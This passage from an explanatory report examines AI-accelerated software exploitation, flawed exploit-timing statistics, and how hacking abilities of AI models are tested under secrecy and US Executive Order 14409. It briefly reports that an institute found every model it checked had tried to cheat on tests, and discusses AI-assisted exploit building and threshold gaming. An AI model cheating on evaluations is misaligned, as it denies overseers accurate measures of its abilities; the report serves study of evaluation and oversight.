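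In *Zero Day Clock* (2026), the VulnDB researcher jericho says he likes the project but thinks the trend comes more from the data than from attackers. His first objection is that the site defines its measurement in two ways. In one place the clock stops when someone confirms an attack, and in another it stops when an exploit becomes available. A working exploit can exist for months before anyone attacks with it, and it may never be used in an attack.

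The starting dates are also doubtful. According to an early version of its methods page, the Zero Day Clock starts counting when a flaw appears in the US National Vulnerability Database, which can be well after the flaw became public. Suppose the photo viewer's maker announces the caption flaw on 1 March, attackers exploit it on 5 March and the database lists it on 10 March. Defenders had four days' warning, but the Clock records minus five days and counts the flaw as a zero-day. Mistakes like this may explain why the Clock counted 320 zero-days in 2024 and VulnDB only 89.

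Gaps in the old data are a different problem, because they would make exploitation in the early years look slower than it was. Few people kept systematic records of exploited flaws in 2018, and CISA's catalogue didn't exist until November 2021. CISA publishes the date it listed a flaw, not the date of the first attack. If attackers used a flaw in the summer of 2018 and the earliest surviving record is CISA's, the flaw will seem to have taken more than three years to exploit.

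Recent years have the opposite bias, because slow attacks on new flaws haven't happened yet. If attackers never sped up, and each year's ten exploited flaws were always first attacked 1, 5, 20, 60, 200, 400, 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,400 days after publication, the median for an old year would be 300 days. But researchers who looked at ten new flaws 100 days after publication would see only the first four attacks, with a median of 12.5 days. To avoid this bias, they would have to give every year the same waiting time, for instance by comparing the share of each year's flaws that attackers exploited within 30 days.

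The one-minute forecast doesn't follow from the Clock's own trend. jericho quotes a fall from 2.3 years to 1.6 days over eight years, which means the time halved about every 11 months. At that rate, it would take another ten years to reach one minute. To get there in two years, as forecast, the fall would have to speed up a great deal.

jericho has an interest in the dispute, since his employer, Flashpoint, sells a rival database with more detailed dates. He also admits that he can't prove his case without the Clock's raw data. Still, his objections are specific, and anyone can check most of them against the site's own definitions. Exploitation has probably become faster, as the PaperCut campaign and exploit_agent suggest, and jericho himself expects that AI could greatly speed up exploit writing. The Clock's figures are too unreliable to show by how much.

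Google's count of zero-days used in real attacks has risen more modestly, from an average of at least 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. August 2026 had 22, and without it the 2026 average would be just under 10. Better detection could account for some of the increase.

### Does speed matter if nobody patches?

Vicens' most experienced source, who had early access to Mythos Preview, said that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months or even years. On this view, better bug-finding changes little, because defenders are already struggling to check and rank the flaws they have and to fix them without breaking anything. Anthropic's own reports have moved slowly through open-source projects, which supports this view.

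The argument describes the defenders' problem well, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Attackers need only one flaw that works on enough machines, and slow patching keeps those machines open to attack. A defender with a backlog of 500 flaws is still exposed, even if finding another wouldn't change much.

For the many systems that people patch slowly by hand, most of the damage from faster exploits comes well before exploit times fall to the Clock's one-minute mark. Suppose that every 30 days, half of the remaining unpatched machines get the patch. An attack 60 days after the patch's release would find 25% of machines unprotected, an attack on day 4 would find 91%, and one in the first minute would find almost 100%. Shortening the delay from 60 days to four would more than triple the number of targets, while shortening it from four days to one minute would add only about 10%. For software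 that updates itself within a day, the first hours matter most.

Cheaper exploits for published flaws could raise the risk even if AI never found another zero-day. At least 93% of known flaws have no recorded exploitation, according to EPSS's figures. Some are useless to attackers, and others are in software that hardly anyone runs. But some probably went unused because writing the exploit cost more than it would earn. An attacker who expected to make $5,000 wouldn't spend $20,000 on an exploit, but might spend $2,000, which is roughly what each Windows exploit cost Xiao and colleagues. Harder exploits may be getting cheaper too. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to help build a three-flaw attack on Chrome in six days. This was a research demonstration, and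 Google has fixed the flaws.

How much the risk rises depends on how many flaws are in that last group, which nobody has measured. The forum study gives a reason to expect fewer than the prices suggest, because most low-level criminals don't write exploits at any price and make their money with old scripts and stolen passwords. But one skilled person can turn a cheap exploit into a script that the others use. Some attackers are also clearly interested in known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze CVEs and test proofs of concept.

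Cheaper exploits would also make the way most organizations prioritize patches less effective. Few can install every patch promptly, so they start with the flaws in CISA's catalogue or those with high EPSS scores. That works well while attackers use only a few percent of known flaws. If lower costs let attackers use 10%, a company that patched only the flaws in the catalogue would be exposed to many more attacks on flaws CISA had not yet listed.

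When an AI system finds a flaw and the maker fixes it, the flaw becomes an N-day, and every machine without the patch becomes a target for a system like exploit_agent. Better discovery makes people safer only if they install the fixes before someone turns them into exploits. The clearest warning sign would be a rise in the share of newly published flaws that attackers exploit within a month, which could double even if zero-day counts stayed flat.

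## Outside testing when the model or the test is secret

Real attacks provide evidence only after someone has done harm, so decisions about releasing a model have to be based on tests. Ideally, someone other than the developer runs them. But developers restrict access to the models that worry them most, and testers keep many of their best tests secret, so nobody else may be able to check the result of even an outside test.

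### Public and secret tests

Anyone can check a public test for mistakes. Because CyberGym's descriptions are public, Epoch AI could read them and estimate that about 5% are too vague.

Public tests become less reliable, though, as their tasks leak into training data. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the AI company Scale says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so their scores rise more than their skill does. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes secret government testing but concedes that a published hacking test could let adversaries work out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

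A secret test avoids these problems, but readers have to trust whoever runs it. They know about the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy range only because AISI reported it. Secrecy also doesn't stop models from becoming too good for a test to measure, since they can improve without having seen the answers. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as saying that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

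Keeping a test secret from the developer is harder than keeping it secret from the public. A tester who runs a restricted model through the developer's service sends every task to the developer's computers. The developer can promise not to keep the tasks or train on them, but outsiders can't easily check. After several rounds of testing, the developer may know the test well while independent experts still haven't seen it.

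### Designs in between

Testers can keep part of a test secret and open up the rest. These designs can also work together.

| Design | What an outsider can verify | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks, published methods | Whether the kinds of task, the grading and the number of attempts make sense | That the tasks are sound and haven't leaked |
| Access for vetted researchers | Whether a result holds up when someone else runs the test | That the researchers got the same version of the model |
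| Published transcripts | What the model did in those runs, including any cheating | That no runs are missing |
| Delayed release | Whatever the testers eventually publish | Everything until then |

DualChem, which Scale built with the US testing center, has private tasks and published methods, though it tests chemistry rather than hacking. Scale has described how experts wrote and reviewed the 600 questions and has reported results for roughly 30 models, the best of which were about 67% accurate. But outsiders can't tell how many answers in the key are wrong. In July, NIST launched a testing program that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes as using sequestered data.

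Testers can make a private test easier to check by writing one pool of tasks, splitting it at random and publishing half. If outsiders find that five of 100 public tasks are faulty, about the same share of the private ones probably are too. The split also helps detect leaks. Suppose a model solves 80 of the 100 public tasks but only 60 of the 100 private ones. The standard error of the difference is about six percentage points, so a 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The model has probably trained on the public tasks or similar material.

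Vetted researchers can run a test themselves with other prompts and budgets, which often change the score. But the developer chooses who gets access and can give them an older checkpoint, as happened with some evaluators of Mythos Preview.

Transcripts are most useful for finding mistakes that the final result hides. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight but makes a serious mistake on the way, which a check of the booking might miss. In a hacking test, a transcript can show whether the model worked out an exploit or found one online. But a transcript of a successful attack on unpatched software also shows attackers how to carry it out. Testers could withhold those transcripts, and if they publish only a sample of the rest, the developer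 shouldn't choose the sample.

Delayed publication works well for flaws that will eventually be patched, and hashes published at the start can show that nobody changed the files in the meantime. The evidence may arrive too late to affect the decision to release a model, but testers who know that others will read their work in six months have good reason to be careful.

### Who tests now

A tester needs access to the model, money, and permission to publish. Whoever controls any of these can influence what the public learns.

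| Tester | Who grants access | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Developers | UK government | AISI, as part of the government |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Developers, under voluntary agreements | US government | The US administration |
| Contracted firms such as Irregular | The developer | Usually the developer | Depends on the contract |
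| Academics | The developer | Research funders, sometimes with free credits from developers | The researchers, within any limits they accepted in return for access |

Developers grant the access in every row. The exception is open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without permission.

AISI has the strongest position of the four. British security agencies got access to Mythos Preview through it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times the $10 million a year that CAISI receives. AISI has also published results that embarrassed developers, such as its finding that every model it checked had tried to cheat. But it depends on those developers for early access, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them.

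CAISI's history shows that a tester can be independent of developers without being free to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give its parent agency, NIST, access to major new models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the description of the new agreements from its website that month without explanation. In April, the White House had forced out CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

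In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency, so CAISI had been publishing by choice. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, arguing in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that its reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

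Despite the pause, the center and AISI published a joint evaluation of the open-weight Kimi K3 in July. But in November the Associated Press reported that the center, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will affect the findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring more money and influence.

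Contracted firms are in a weaker position because a developer can limit their access or stop using them. A firm that wants more work has a reason to be lenient, but also a reputation to protect. Irregular published its own account of GPT-6 Astra but not the test tasks.

Academics usually have more freedom to publish and more reason to let others inspect their methods, but they depend on developers for access to the models. ExploitGym, for example, needed the developers' cooperation, and a developer that disliked the results could refuse to help with the next study.

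### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government had 60 days to create two things. One was a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework that lets developers:

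- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The period in the second item ends when the trusted partners get the model. News reports often shorten this to "30 days before release", but the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The former White House adviser David Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could do the review alongside their other preparations, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*. He also said the framework was meant for models with a large jump in hacking ability, not for every new version.

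The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. The National Law Review points out that NIST, which has traditionally handled AI standards, has only a consultative role. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says CISA has lost a third of its staff under Trump, which probably leaves more of the work to the NSA.

The order is ambiguous about who sets the threshold. It directs the agencies to determine the threshold, then says that "such a determination" belongs to the NSA's director. The think tank IAPS reads this as the agencies setting the threshold and the director deciding which models cross it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as the director doing both. On either reading, the director makes the final decision on each model after consulting other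 officials.

In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects that only the handover of a model is voluntary, and that the NSA can label a model as covered based on a test its developer can't see or contest. He is right, but the label alone creates no duty under the order, which expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

However, the government has other ways to pressure developers. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy mentions an export-control order that shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days this summer. Developers who remember that order may not feel free to refuse.

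### What has happened since August

The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the finished version with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the officials didn't intend to publish it. The order makes the benchmark classified, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

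Companies that weren't at the meeting had to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms, as Semafor had anticipated in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics worry the government is quietly choosing who gets a head start. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organizations had early access to models, with no published criteria for choosing those organizations.

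On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He didn't name the companies it was talking to or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), his remarks don't establish that the program was fully running. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

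The White House has also told developers that the program won't include open-weight models. This is a strange gap if the program is meant to catch dangerous models before release, because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model afterwards.

### How much needs to be classified

The best argument for a classified test is that the NSA can use unpublishable material, such as unpatched flaws or the layout of military networks. Defense One, relaying the New York Times, reports that the NSA already uses Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Reed, a columnist in Semafor's *View*, argues that the framework is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

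That use also gives the NSA an interest in the result. If it wants early access to every model, it might prefer a low threshold, which would cover more of them. It might also prefer not to publicize an ability that it hopes to use against other countries. These motives are reasons to want someone else to check the NSA's decisions, though they don't show that it will judge models badly.

Hickok mainly objects that the public can't learn what the threshold is, how the government set it or whether officials apply it consistently. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, and it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. Critics with quite different politics have made similar complaints. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian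 think tank, objects to a "black-boxed" evaluation with undisclosed criteria and trusted partners.

These critics are right that the case for secret tasks doesn't justify keeping everything else secret. De Mooy suggests copying export controls, under which the government has published simple limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review. She also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

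These figures would show outsiders whether reviews finish on time and how often they lead to restrictions, but not whether the classified test measures hacking ability well. Developers could also game a precise public threshold by aiming to finish just below it. De Mooy acknowledges that limits on the computing power used in training, such as the 10²⁶ operations in some US proposals, have this problem. A description in words, like OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" level, would be harder to game but would leave more to the NSA's judgment.

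Secrecy can also harm security. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, told Federal News Network that classified benchmarks and nondisclosure rules would delay access to the models for defenders who could use them now. The trusted-partner program should shorten the delay for some defenders, but it may not include others, such as small hospitals.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

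In October, the Federation of American Scientists made two proposals that would keep the test classified. The first is to have outside assessors examine the government's evaluation standards. The Defense Department would choose the assessors from the federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers work for the government under long-term agreements but aren't government offices. They already have secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision on each model.

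It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. A regional power company could then check whether it qualifies, and complain if the government rejected it but accepted a similar company.

The outside assessors would help catch errors that the NSA might miss in its own test, such as faulty tasks or a grader that models can fool. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of the suggested centers, so those centers would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. The public also wouldn't see the assessors' findings unless the government released them, so the proposal addresses the worry about errors much better than Hickok's objection. The published criteria would provide more openness, but only about who gets access.

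### The comparison with drug approval

Hickok contrasts the order with drug approval, where regulators publish their criteria and outsiders can eventually review the records. Drug companies also pay for most trials of their own products, so developer funding doesn't automatically make a test worthless. Other safeguards matter more than who pays. In the US, a company generally has to register its later-stage trials in a public database, which makes failed trials harder to hide. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then examines the detailed results and can refuse approval.

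Registration matters because anyone who repeats a test in secret can report only the result they want. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing a trial by luck, a company that secretly runs ten trials has about a 40% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An AI developer could choose among runs in the same way, and might want a high score to impress customers or a low one to justify a release. Developers and testers could prevent this without revealing any of the tasks if they announced the checkpoint, the budget and the number of attempts in advance, then published the result whatever it was.

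Other parts of the comparison fail. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, but De Mooy says the government has no statutory authority to make developers submit their models for this review. Publishing a hacking test can help attackers and spoil the test for later models, whereas publishing a drug trial doesn't make the disease harder to treat.

Drug trials mostly measure what happens to typical patients who take a fixed dose, whereas the danger from a hacking model comes from people who deliberately look for its most harmful use and may try hundreds of times. Unlike a drug, which stays the same after approval, a model can also become much better at hacking when someone gives it a better scaffold or a larger budget, even if its developer never changes it. A 30-day review before release could therefore miss abilities that appear a few months later.
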